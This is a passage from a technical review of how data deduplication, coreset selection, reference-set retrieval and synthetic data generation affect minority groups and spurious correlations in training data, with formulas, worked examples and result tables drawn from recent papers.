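Some recent changes to deduplication could help with uneven spacing. *GPIC* (2026), a collection of images from Flickr and Wikimedia, uses embeddings from a copy-detection model to find near-duplicates. Its developers noticed that pictures could be visibly different even at a similarity above 0.95, and they set cautious thresholds. This step removed about 8% of the images, leaving about 101 million of roughly 110 million. If few distinct pictures are merged, the encoder is less likely to shrink one group more than another. However, the developers prefer to keep the highest-resolution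 copy, which could favour people with better cameras when different photographs are grouped as duplicates.

*CuraWeb* (2026) replaces the single cutoff for text with a weighted vote on documents whose similarity is between 0.90 and 1, to save specialised technical documents that a fixed threshold would drop. The vote could also save minority groups' writing, but that would need its own test. Templates pose a particular risk when deduplicating text. Abbas and colleagues found that even a strict threshold matches documents that follow one template and differ only in a few words, such as a name or a place. If most pages about a region's towns follow a template, deduplication could remove nearly all of them.

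*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as language models become more capable, documents with the same meaning but different wording push their training in the same direction, much as exact copies do. Developers of larger models may therefore have more reason to lower their similarity thresholds and remove these documents as well as exact copies. Differences in spacing between groups would matter most at these lower thresholds.

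Researchers could now test this directly on web data, using the labels that Girrbach and colleagues produced for the people in LAION-400M. They could run SemDeDup on that dataset at several thresholds and count how many people from each group remain, then repeat the count with a copy-detection model that removes the same number of images. If the gaps between groups appeared only with CLIP and widened as the threshold fell, the likely cause would be the way CLIP spaces images. If both encoders produced the same gaps, it would be more likely that people repost some groups' pictures more often.

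## Choosing small subsets by distance or difficulty

A coreset is a small subset meant to train a model nearly as well as the full dataset. Removing near-duplicates rarely makes a dataset small enough, because keeping only a tenth of the data also means dropping many examples that resemble no others. Developers therefore rank examples either by their distance from others in embedding space or by how hard they are for a model to learn.

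Examples from a rare group are often both unusual and hard, so one would expect the effect on that group to depend on which end of the ranking a developer keeps. Experiments only partly support this.

### Distance scores and learning scores

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) used k-means to cluster the embeddings of ImageNet pictures, then scored each picture by its cosine distance to the nearest cluster centre. The lowest-scoring pictures looked alike, while the highest-scoring ones looked like outliers. Dropping the 20% of pictures closest to the centres did not reduce the trained model's accuracy. A developer who has class labels can instead measure each picture's distance to the average embedding of its class.

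Greedy k-center, another distance method, repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything chosen so far. It spreads the subset over the embedding space, so it keeps outliers and thins out crowded regions. Like deduplication, it would keep fewer pictures of a group whose embeddings lie close together.

Learning scores come from training a preliminary model on the full dataset and recording how it does on each example. The EL2N score is the length of the model's error:

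EL2N(x) = ‖p(x) − y‖

Here p(x) lists the probabilities the model gives to each class, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes, an example scores 0.14 if the model gives the correct class 90%, and 1.13 if it gives the correct class 20%. An uncertainty score is higher when the model spreads its probabilities more evenly. A forgetting score counts how often the model gets an example right and later gets it wrong.

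The developer then needs a policy for selecting examples, such as keeping those with the lowest scores, the highest scores, scores near the median, or some from every level. Sorscher and colleagues found that a model needs easy examples to learn the basics when data is scarce, but learns more from hard ones when data is plentiful.

### Why the choice could matter for minorities

Suppose a cluster contains pictures of 90 male and 10 female doctors, with the men at 0 and the women at 1 along one direction of the embedding space. The cluster's centre is at 0.1, so the men are 0.1 away from it and the women are 0.9 away. Keeping the most typical pictures, those nearest the centre, would drop the women first, while keeping the least typical would retain them.

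This effect may be weak in practice. If the women form their own cluster, they have their own centre and no longer count as unusual. Gender is also only one of many directions in which pictures differ, and squared distances add up over all of them. In this example, gender adds 0.80 more for a woman than for a man. If pose, lighting and surroundings add anywhere from 5 to 15, gender will hardly change the ranking.

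Learning scores can separate groups more sharply when the data contain a spurious correlation, a link between a label and an irrelevant feature that holds in the training data but not in general. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analysed a simplified network with two classes. Let α be the share of examples that fit the correlation, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the irrelevant feature and the relevant one. The network learns the irrelevant feature first if

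β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

If 95% of the examples fit the correlation, the irrelevant feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the relevant one. For a while, examples that fit the correlation then have an expected loss below 0.69, the loss from random guessing, and examples that go against it have a higher loss. This happens no matter how clear the relevant feature is. A score based on loss would therefore rank a clear picture of a rare combination as hard, and keeping only easy examples would remove it.

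### Ten datasets with known correlations

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested these ideas on eight image datasets and two text datasets. One of them, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Another, Urbancars-C, pairs city cars with city objects and country cars with country objects. In a third, Metashift, cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors.

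They compared five scores: distance to the nearest cluster centre, distance to the class centre, EL2N, uncertainty and forgetting. They applied five selection policies, including random selection, and gave each class an equal share of the subset where the data allowed. Every model trained for the same number of steps, regardless of subset size. The experiment on SemDeDup had neither equal training nor a random subset of equal size for comparison.

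They measured the skew of each subset by its bias level:

bias level = largest value of P(a | y) / P(a), over all features a and classes y

The bias level is a feature's frequency within a class divided by its frequency in the whole subset. In a subset with two classes of equal size, the level can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if the feature never occurs in the other class. Small differences near that limit therefore matter more than they seem to. The last column below, calculated from the bias levels, gives the feature's frequency in the other class as a percentage of its frequency in its own class.

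| Subsets with 10% of the data | Bias level | Relative frequency in the other class |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, random | 1.87 | 7% |
| Waterbirds, cluster distance, four policies | 1.89 to 2.00 | 6% to 0% |
| Urbancars-C, random | 1.92 | 4% |
| Urbancars-C, cluster distance, four policies | 1.92 to 1.93 | 4% |
| Urbancars-C, EL2N, hardest | 1.54 | 30% |
| Urbancars-C, EL2N, easiest | 2.0 | about 0% |

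On Urbancars-C, selecting by cluster distance left the skew almost the same as in a random subset. Selecting by EL2N either greatly reduced the skew or removed nearly all the exceptions, depending on the policy.

Dharmasiri and colleagues also tested whether high scores identify the examples that go against the correlation. They used average precision, which is 100% if all those examples rank first and about equal to their share of the dataset if the ranking is random. On Urbancars-C, where chance is 5.0%, distance to the class centre scored 5.2%, rising to 6.8% after they fine-tuned the encoder on the dataset. The forgetting score reached 13.8%. EL2N and uncertainty did much better than chance on all five datasets in the main comparison.

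They concluded that embedding scores are less likely to worsen a skew by accident. This fits the results for Urbancars-C, but fits some of the other datasets less well. On Waterbirds, all four policies based on cluster distance gave a higher bias level than random selection. A level of 2.00 means that one of the rare combinations disappeared from the subset. On Celeb-A, a set of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women, the two families of scores picked out the exceptions about equally well. The same was true of the text dataset MultiNLI and of Urbancars-A, which has two spurious features.

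The encoder may also matter. For images, Dharmasiri and colleagues used networks pretrained to classify the objects in ImageNet. They didn't test CLIP, whose embeddings carry the associations with gender and race described earlier.

### Accuracy does not follow the bias level

They then trained a classifier on each subset and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which a model does worst. A group here is a combination of class and feature, such as waterbirds over land. These are the results for subsets with 40% of the data:

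| Dataset | Random | Cluster distance, most typical | Cluster distance, least typical | EL2N, easiest | EL2N, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 87.2% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 37.1% | 50.9% | 30.2% | 74.6% |
| Urbancars-A | 16.8% | 9.6% | 11.2% | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Urbancars-B | 44.8% | 26.4% | 43.2% | 15.6% | 52.0% |
| Urbancars-C | 52.0% | 44.0% | 42.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
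| Metashift | 73.8% | 56.9% | 73.3% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| Nico-spurious | 44.0% | 36.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 58.3% | 55.2% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Civilcomments | 77.4% | 79.3% | 77.8% | 43.2% | 63.0% |
| Celeb-A | 58.9% | 78.9% | 41.7% | 79.0% | 38.3% |

Keeping the most typical examples by cluster distance gave lower worst-group accuracy than random selection on eight of the ten datasets. Selecting data by an embedding score can therefore do considerable harm even if the score barely identifies the exceptions.

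The bias levels above are for 10% subsets and these accuracies are for 40% subsets, so they can't be paired. Dharmasiri and colleagues also report accuracies at 10%, and the mismatch between bias level and accuracy is just as clear there. On Urbancars-C, the four subsets chosen by cluster distance had nearly identical bias levels, but their worst-group accuracy ranged from 27.6% to 48.8%. With EL2N, the hardest and easiest examples had very different bias levels, but their worst-group accuracies were only six points apart, at 53.6% and 47.6%.

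The result for Celeb-A shows how this can happen. The task is to tell blond people from everyone else, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. Blond people's half of a 40% subset would be 20% of the dataset, but they make up only about 15%, so every policy keeps all of them. The jump from 58.9% to 78.9% must therefore come from which of the other people stayed, not from keeping more blond men.

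A likely explanation is that selecting the most typical people with other hair colours leaves out borderline cases, such as light brown hair. A model trained on few such cases would label more people blond, which would raise accuracy on blond men and lower it on people who aren't blond. Average accuracy did fall, from 93.4% to 88.8%. Keeping the hardest examples, as measured by EL2N, had the opposite effect, raising average accuracy to 94.9% and lowering worst-group accuracy to 38.3%.

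In Waterbirds, by contrast, the policy can remove the rare group. Waterbirds make up about 23% of the dataset, so a 40% subset leaves out roughly 150 of them. Only 56 waterbirds are pictured against land, and keeping the most typical waterbirds could exclude all 56.

Difficulty within a group also matters. Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets of Waterbirds and Urbancars-C, fixing the number of examples from each group and varying only which ones they chose. Choosing the hardest examples gave a worst-group accuracy no better than choosing at random, and often lower. Very hard examples include mislabelled pictures and pictures too unusual for a model to learn much from, and these can dominate small subsets. With 10% of Metashift, the hardest examples by EL2N gave a worst-group accuracy of 11.4%, compared with 58.5% for a random subset. Leaving out the hardest 3% helped in several such cases,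 although it raised the bias level.

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, find and remove the individual training examples that cause a model's failures on minority groups. This can remove far less data than balancing group sizes.

Selecting easy examples can lower worst-group accuracy while barely changing average accuracy. On Waterbirds, training on the easiest 10% of examples by EL2N gave an average accuracy of 95.1%, compared with 95.3% for a random 10%, but worst-group accuracy was 29.1% instead of 40.5%.

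### How stable the results are

Dharmasiri and colleagues report accuracies without error ranges, and chance probably had a large effect on some of them. On Celeb-A, the worst-group accuracy of random subsets rose from 47.2% with 5% of the data to 75.6% with 10%, then fell to 58.9% with 40% and rose again to 73.3% with 60%. Keeping typical pictures did better than random selection with 40% of the data but worse with 60%, where it reached 58.9% compared with 73.3% for random selection.

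Fazla and Hashemi repeated part of the comparison at 10%, averaging three training runs. These are their worst-group accuracies:

| Examples kept | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Metashift | Urbancars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Most typical by distance | 59.8% | 0.0% | 38.2% | 38.8% |
| Least typical by distance | 75.4% | 58.2% | 38.0% | 27.5% |
| Easiest by EL2N | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
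| Hardest by EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Their own method | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |
| All the data | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |

Keeping typical examples did worse than random selection on all four datasets, though on Waterbirds and the coloured digits the difference is within the variation between runs. Keeping unusual examples helped on those two datasets and hurt on the other two. The table gives mixed support to the idea that distance scores are safer than learning scores. On Waterbirds, keeping typical examples by distance did much less harm than keeping easy examples by EL2N, but on Metashift it did more.

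They also tested *D2 Pruning* (2023), a method that weighs an example's difficulty against its similarity to other examples. On Metashift, combining EL2N with similarities from a ResNet, a standard image network, gave a worst-group accuracy of 26.9%, while using similarities from CLIP gave 78.0%. On the other three datasets, the choice of encoder made a difference of about five points or less. The encoder can therefore matter a lot, but nobody could have predicted CLIP's advantage on Metashift from its name alone.

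Fazla and Hashemi's own method shows that selection can also reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations without group labels. It first trains a network with extra weight on the examples that are already easy for it, so that the network relies on the irrelevant feature. Images that are hard for this network probably go against the correlation, and the method keeps as many of them as fit in the subset. It then trains a second network to learn what the first one missed, and uses the second network's losses to fill any remaining places. On all four datasets, a model trained on the resulting tenth of the data had higher worst-group accuracy than one trained on all of it.

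### Gaps between classes

Dharmasiri and colleagues gave classes equal shares because selecting by these scores otherwise makes the classes unbalanced. Sorscher and colleagues had found that every score they tried on ImageNet made class sizes more unequal, whether they dropped easy images or hard ones, while random selection did not. Nearly all images had low scores in some classes and high scores in others, so any cutoff removed a much larger share of some classes than of others.

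They responded by guaranteeing each class at least half the images it would have kept if all classes had shrunk equally. With this minimum, models trained on 80% of ImageNet lost only slightly more accuracy on the hardest classes than on the rest.

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) compared the worst-class accuracy of EL2N, forgetting, greedy k-center and other methods without such a floor. Dynamic Uncertainty, a learning-based method, had one of the best average accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. But it removed more examples from the classes that were difficult for a model trained on all the data, and when only 10% of the data remained, some classes had no examples left. None of the methods did well on the worst class, though at some subset sizes several did slightly better than training on the full dataset.

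The remedy they propose, DRoP, sets a quota for each class in proportion to its error rate and then chooses at random within the class. If d is the share of the dataset to keep and r is the accuracy for a class, then

share of the class to keep = d × (1 − r) / Z

where Z is the average error rate over the whole dataset. Suppose two classes have 100 pictures each, the model gets 90% of one and 60% of the other right, and the developer wants to keep half. The error rates are 10% and 40%, and Z is 25%. DRoP keeps 20 pictures of the easy class and 80 of the hard one.

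Vysogorets and colleagues added these quotas to several methods. The results below are for half of CIFAR-100. GraNd is a learning score that measures how strongly an example would change the model.

| Choice within each class | Average accuracy | Worst class | Average with quotas | Worst class with quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.8% | 30.1% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Forgetting | 65.2% | 34.0% | 64.8% | 34.0% |
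| GraNd | 58.5% | 31.7% | 55.9% | 30.1% |

A model trained on the full dataset averaged 70.0% accuracy and reached 35.8% on its worst class. Random selection with quotas, using half the data, therefore raised worst-class accuracy by nearly ten points but lowered average accuracy by about six. The same quotas did not improve worst-class accuracy when examples were selected by forgetting or GraNd.

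Their explanation uses two classes whose examples lie along a line, with a single dividing point as the classifier. The narrow class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the wide class has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are the same size, the dividing point with the fewest errors misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Randomly removing half of the narrow class moves that point and makes both error rates 9.1%.

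Removing the most typical examples instead, those within 0.5 of their class average, takes away 68% of the narrow class and 38% of the wide one, so the narrow class again ends up about half as large. But all the examples near the dividing point remain, so the best dividing point doesn't move and the errors stay at 4.8% and 12.1%. The previous subset has nearly the same class sizes but corrects the gap.

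*UNSEEN* (2025) attributes part of the growing gap between classes to scoring examples with a model that trained on them. When a model scored only examples it had not trained on, the subsets contained more examples from the hard classes, and accuracy varied less between classes as the subsets shrank.

### From backgrounds to people

Researchers use backgrounds and object classes because they know which group each picture belongs to and can set the strength of the correlation. The same mechanism should broadly apply to pictures of people. If most pictures captioned "doctor" show men, a model may learn to treat a man's face as evidence of a doctor, and pictures of women doctors will then get high difficulty scores.

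The effects may not be the same size for groups of people. Correlations between groups of people and labels are often weaker than the 95% in Waterbirds. In Fazla and Hashemi's analysis, if only 70% of the examples fit the correlation, the irrelevant feature has to be 2.5 times as strong as the relevant one before a network learns it first. Backgrounds may also affect embeddings more than faces do. When Fazla and Hashemi looked for the most similar pairs of Waterbirds pictures, both a ResNet and CLIP matched pictures with similar backgrounds even if the birds were quite different. Distance scores that depend mainly on surroundings could still disadvantage a group of people, for example if the encoder places pictures of homes in poor countries far from most other pictures.

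Object classes are a looser stand-in for groups of people. A model does badly on a class when it confuses that class with others, but a model recognising doctors doesn't have to choose between men and women. Quotas like DRoP's also need labels. When Vysogorets and colleagues applied DRoP's quotas to the groups in Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose to about the level of more complicated methods, but web data rarely have labels for groups of people.

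Two of the ten datasets, Celeb-A and Civilcomments, concern people, and they are the two on which keeping typical examples gave a higher worst-group accuracy than random selection at 40%. Civilcomments is a set of online comments in which those that mention groups such as women, Muslims or Black people are more often labelled toxic. The gain on Civilcomments was only 1.9 points, and the gain on Celeb-A reversed at 60%, so these results don't establish that selecting by distance helps groups of people. They do mean that the harm found with backgrounds can't be assumed to apply to groups of people.

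There is also some evidence from languages. Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues, in *FairCore*, proved that if a coreset of m examples serves only the average over all groups, the extra error for a group is at least proportional to

(variance of the group × size of the dataset / size of the group) / m

so a group that makes up 5% of the data has a minimum four times as high as one that makes up 20%, other things being equal. Small groups also get few examples in a random subset, however, so much of this disadvantage may come from having less data and not from the way a score selects it. On three benchmarks of languages from the Global South, their method, which guarantees accuracy for every group, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 14.2 points over random selection when it kept 10% of the data, without a significant loss in average accuracy.

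## Selecting or generating examples to match a reference set

A developer who knows what a model will be used for can look for training data that matches that use instead of looking for a coreset. The developer gathers a reference set, such as a few hundred medical questions, and uses an encoder to find similar examples in the pool or to check whether newly generated ones are similar.

These methods often improve average performance. But no one seems to have compared their effects on different groups of people, so those effects have to be inferred from how the methods work.

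### Retrieving the nearest examples

RDS+ selects texts for teaching a language model to follow instructions. It embeds each text as a weighted average of the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers the network computes for each word), giving later words more weight. It then goes through the reference examples in turn, adding for each one the not-yet-chosen text with the highest cosine similarity to it.

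Meta built the training set for its image encoder DINOv2 in a similar way. It started from curated collections, including ImageNet and a set of landmark photographs, and retrieved similar pictures from a pool of more than a billion web images. It didn't use captions, so the problems with language and alt text described earlier don't arise. But the encoder that measured similarity had also been trained on ImageNet, so any gap in ImageNet could affect both the reference set and the similarity scores.

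LESS compares gradients instead of hidden states. An example's gradient describes how the model's loss on it changes with the model's weights, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the model takes a small training step on example a, its loss on reference example b changes by about

change in loss on b ≈ −η × (g_a · g_b)

where η is the step size and g_a and g_b are the two gradients. When the gradients point the same way, training on a also helps with b. LESS favours such examples, using cosine similarity so that the gradients' lengths don't matter, and adds up the scores from several stages of training.

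The choice between hidden states and gradients can matter for stereotypes. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. In its last layer, an example's gradient points in either the same direction as its hidden state or the opposite direction, depending on the label. Two texts with similar hidden states therefore have similar gradients if their labels match and nearly opposite ones if they don't.

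Suppose a classifier predicts occupations from biographies, and every Maria in the reference set is a nurse. An otherwise similar biography of a Maria who is a doctor would have a similar hidden state but a different label. Selection by hidden states might keep it, while selection by gradients would rank it near the bottom, because training on it makes the model worse at the reference examples. Gradient methods may therefore reproduce a link between group and label more closely than hidden-state methods do, though Du and colleagues didn't test this.

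### How the reference set and the encoder shape the result

Suppose a developer retrieves the same number of pictures for each reference picture. Let q be a group's share of the reference set, a the share of pictures retrieved for its members that also show the group, and b the share of pictures retrieved for everyone else that show it. Then

group's share of the selected data = q × a + (1 − q) × b

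The table applies this to an encoder that works equally well for everyone and to one that often confuses the group's pictures with others:

| Group's share of the reference set | Accurate encoder (a = 98%, b = 2%) | Encoder weak on the group (a = 60%, b = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 31.0% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 7.8% |

The pool's composition affects the result only through a and b. If the group made up half of the pool but 10% of the reference set, retrieval would cut its share to 11.6%, even with an accurate encoder. If the group made up 5% of the pool, a balanced reference set could raise its share to half, provided the pool had enough pictures of it. Retrieval can therefore reduce a skew as well as amplify one. The reference set is small enough for a developer to check by hand.

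The result also depends on how the developer combines the similarities. Some methods rank the pool by each example's highest similarity to any reference example and keep the top of the list. This would favour groups whose embeddings lie close together. Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP places pictures of women closer together than pictures of men, so this rule might select more pictures of women, whereas SemDeDup would tend to remove them.

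Du and colleagues also measured how much the selected examples change with the representation. They ran LESS's selection rule on two language tasks, once with gradients and once with hidden states. The two selections had an overlap of about 0.3 on both tasks, where 1 means identical selections. Using gradients for both, they also compared a search for relevant examples with a search for difficult ones and found overlaps of 0.79 and 0.86. They concluded that the representation influences the selection more than the algorithm does.

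Their figures for hidden states don't fit that conclusion so well. The overlap between relevant examples and difficult ones (those far from the cluster centres) was only 0.06 and 0.08, so matching a reference set by hidden states seems to have left out almost all of the difficult examples. If a minority's texts are also far from the centres, the method would drop them too, though the coreset experiments suggest that distance is often a weak indicator of group membership.

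### Ranking whole synthetic datasets

*SynQuE* (Chen and Zhong, 2025) uses a small sample of unlabeled real examples to rank generated datasets, so a developer can choose among them before training on any. On a task that involves turning questions into database queries, training on the three top-ranked datasets gave 38.4% accuracy, compared with 30.4% for datasets chosen indiscriminately.

One of their scores, Proxy-A-Distance, comes from a classifier that tries to tell real embeddings from synthetic ones:

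PAD = 1 − 2 × (the classifier's error rate)

If the classifier can only guess, its error rate is 50% and the distance is 0, the best possible result. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the real sample, 2% of one synthetic dataset and 20% of another, and both datasets otherwise match the real sample. For the first dataset, the classifier can only guess. For the second, it can call every member of the group synthetic and everyone else real, which lowers its error rate to 41% and raises the distance to 0.18, so the dataset with more of the group ranks lower.

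This ranking is right if the real sample reflects the people who will use the model, but small samples often underrepresent some groups by chance, which makes the ranking wrong. A random sample of 50 people has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

Chen and Zhong also propose a score that needs no reference sample. It measures how widely a dataset's embeddings spread around their cluster centres, so it depends on how far apart the encoder places them. If the encoder places pictures of a group close together, those pictures would add little to the score, however varied the people in them are.

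On complex tasks such as web navigation, a different score worked best, in which a language model lists how real and synthetic samples differ and then uses the list to judge each synthetic example. A person can also read the list and might notice that a group is missing from the data, which is harder to do from a distance between embeddings.

Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, studied which synthetic examples to add to a set of real ones. They proved that, for linear models with enough real data, the test error depends on the covariance of the synthetic data (how widely the data spread in each direction and which features vary together) but not on its average. In their experiments with neural networks, choosing synthetic images whose covariance matched that of the real images did as well as or better than several other methods.

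Matching the covariance doesn't guarantee the right mix of groups. If a group with share p differs from everyone else by a distance d along one direction, it adds p × (1 − p) × d² to the variance in that direction. Shares of 5% and 95% add the same amount, so a synthetic dataset could match the real variance in that direction perfectly with the minority and the majority swapped. The method is more likely to copy a skew in the real data, because it takes the real data as its target.

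### Finding missing features with a sparse autoencoder

A language model can also write examples to fill specific gaps. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FAC Synthesis, a method that looks for features that appear in the reference set but not in the training data, then has a language model write examples with those features.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's hidden states in a more readable form. A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning. The autoencoder therefore learns a large collection of directions, called features, and describes each hidden state x as a combination of a few of them:

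z = ReLU(xW)

reconstruction = zWᵀ

Each column of W is one feature's direction, z lists how active each feature is, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible to x while keeping most entries of z at zero.

If a hidden state is (3, 4) and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), their activations are 3, 4 and 5. An autoencoder that can keep only one feature keeps the third, the most active, and reconstructs the hidden state exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Li and colleagues' autoencoder had 65,536 features for hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and kept the 20 most active features for each word or word fragment. They trained it on about 711,000 queries, using the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

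To find out what a feature responds to, the method collects the ten text fragments that activate it most and has another language model, GPT-4o mini, summarise them. One feature responded to questions about robbery and another to requests for help cheating in exams. GPT-4o mini also judges whether each feature is relevant to the task.

Let F(P) be the relevant features that at least one reference example activates, and F(Q) those that at least one training example activates. Feature activation coverage is

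coverage = |F(Q)| / |F(P)|

where the bars mean the number of features in the set. If the reference examples activate 100 relevant features and the training data activate 80 of those and no others, coverage is 80% and 20 features are missing.

For each missing feature, a language model writes several candidates from the summary. The method picks one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and shows both to the generator as a guide for writing more. It then keeps the new examples that activate the feature most.

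Li and colleagues compared this with seven other ways of generating data, using the same number of examples for each:

| Task | Without generated data | Best other method | FAC Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic queries (area under the precision-recall curve) | 39.0% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| Predicting which answer people prefer (accuracy) | 62.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Following instructions (win rate against GPT-4 Turbo) | 1.8% | 11.1% | 21.3% |

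On the instruction task, 2,000 examples gave about the same win rate as 300,000 from MAGPIE, an earlier method. MAGPIE's win rate with only 2,000 examples was 6.7%. GPT-4 Turbo also judged which answers were better, so the win rates partly reflect its preferences.

The correlation between coverage and performance was 0.95 for toxicity detection and lower on the other tasks, down to 0.72 for following instructions. On toxicity detection, targeting missing features also did better than choosing features at random (50.6%) or filling gaps between clusters of ordinary hidden states (45.6%). These results are good evidence that an encoder's internal features can guide the generation of useful data.

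### What coverage can't detect

Li and colleagues report no results for demographic groups. In their impact statement, they warn that people could use the method to generate harmful content, but they don't discuss bias. The definition of coverage nevertheless suggests several ways the method could overlook a group.

If nobody in the reference set writes in Nigerian Pidgin, F(P) has no feature for the language. The method then never counts that feature as missing or generates an example for it, and coverage can reach 100% without any text in the language. In the mathematical argument for the method, extra features also count as error. Once the training data cover all the reference features, the simplified distance from the target is the logarithm of |F(Q)| / |F(P)|, which is zero only if the data have no other relevant features. If the reference set has 100 features, adding ten for people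 absent from it would raise that distance from 0 to 0.095.

A single example counts as full coverage, so if the reference set has 400 texts about female surgeons and the training data have one, the method detects no gap. Li and colleagues tried weighting features by how often they occur or how strongly they respond, but performance on toxicity detection barely changed (61.7% and 63.0%, compared with 62.6% without weighting). However, one overall score can't show whether frequency matters for a small group.

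Coverage also doesn't measure which features occur together. If one feature responds to women and another to surgeons, a text about a female teacher and one about a male surgeon cover both. The training data can then lack female surgeons, which is an association bias.

The autoencoder may have no feature for a group. In the example with (3, 4), removing the third feature would leave activations of 3 and 4. Keeping only the larger one would reconstruct (0, 4), and the text would look like an ordinary case of the second feature. The autoencoder learns features that reduce its average error, so it may not learn one for a pattern that is rare in its training text. Doubling the number of features to 131,072 hardly changed toxicity detection, but the overall score is again weak evidence about rare patterns.

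The features also depend on the language model. In the toxicity task, Mistral 7B activated the most relevant features, and Qwen2 7B activated the fewest that were clearly toxic. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2 on data generated from Llama's features instead of its own features, performance rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points. The gaps found using a model's own features are evidently not always the ones that matter most for training it. A developer could compare several models' features to see whether a group is missing from one model's set.

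A feature can also exist and still be dropped because GPT-4o mini labels it irrelevant. Two annotators checked features that it had labeled relevant, and both agreed with it on 84% to 86% of them. They didn't check a sample of the features it had rejected, so these figures don't measure how often it discards useful ones. The model's instructions can help it keep useful features. For predicting people's preferences, they count sensitivity to international differences as helpful, such as not assuming that "football" means American football.

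In the toxicity task, a feature is relevant if it shows people being demeaned for their race, religion or disability, and the generator must then write an explicitly toxic query every time. If a feature responds to a group's name as well as to the insult, the new data will contain that name only in toxic queries. A classifier could then learn to treat the name as a sign of toxicity, a spurious correlation much like the one in Civilcomments. Adding a harmless query that names the group for each toxic one that does would probably reduce the risk.

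### Filling sparse regions with generated images

*Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data* (Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that representations can be used to find and repair gaps. Its method, BRIDGE, needs no labels or separate reference set. It uses the model being trained as the encoder and treats sparse regions of the embedding space as gaps.

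After each round of training, BRIDGE embeds every image and computes each image's average squared distance to its 100 nearest neighbours. It selects 500 varied images from a band of fairly high distances, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 makes five variants of each. The generator works from the image without a text prompt and changes details such as texture, pose or colour. Training then continues on the enlarged dataset, which grows from about 10,000 images to about 20,000 over five rounds of training.

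Laitenberger and colleagues tested BRIDGE on five image collections, training a simple classifier on the resulting embeddings for each of seven recognition tasks. Adding generated images raised average accuracy by 2.4 to 10.6 percentage points over the same training method without them. In a separate comparison, generated variants did about as well as real images held back from the dataset (41.5% and 40.7%).

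The choice of images mattered a great deal. These are the averages for one of the collections, a version of ImageNet with some very rare classes:

| Images that the generator varied | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| Random images | 35.5% |
| The images farthest from their neighbours | 34.3% |
| A band starting at the 75th percentile of distance (BRIDGE) | 42.3% |
| A band starting at the 1st percentile | 42.1% |

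Generating variants of the wrong images was apparently worse than generating none. Replacing Stable Diffusion 3 with FLUX, another image generator, lowered the average to 35.0%. A method that generated more images for small clusters in CLIP's embedding space gained at most 0.3 points over training without generated images.

However, the last row of the table makes it doubtful that BRIDGE works by filling sparse regions. BRIDGE picks images near the most common distance within its band. If the band starts at the 1st percentile, those should be fairly typical images, yet they worked as well as images from sparser regions. Both versions also spread their choices over the embedding space, unlike random selection, so variety may explain much of the gain.

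Another experiment raises the same doubt. Laitenberger and colleagues made an unbalanced version of a balanced dataset, keeping between 5 and 1,280 images per class. Without BRIDGE, average accuracy was 31.1% on the unbalanced data and 31.2% on a balanced subset of the same expected size. BRIDGE raised accuracy on the unbalanced data to 42.3%. The imbalance had lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points, so correcting it can't account for an 11-point gain. BRIDGE also trained on more images and with about 1.5 times as many updates in most of the main comparisons, although it still gained 2.0 to 2.8 points with three training methods when the number of updates was equal.

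The method may also pass over the rarest groups. It excludes the 1% of images farthest from their neighbours, because these include damaged pictures and others that the generator can't vary faithfully. But in a dataset of 10,000, it actually leaves out about the farthest 5%, because it draws its 500 images from the 2,000 just above the 75th percentile. If an image belongs to a class with five members, at least 96 of its 100 nearest neighbours must come from other classes. Unless those look similar to it, the image will score very high and may be excluded.

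The tests involve cars, aircraft, flowers, pets and other objects, and one of the five collections deliberately excludes people. BRIDGE shows that generated images can improve an encoder, but not that they improve it for underrepresented groups of people. Laitenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the generator introduces biases from its own training data. These biases could build up, since 34% to 45% of the images selected by the last round of generation were generated.

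### Realistic examples or caricatures

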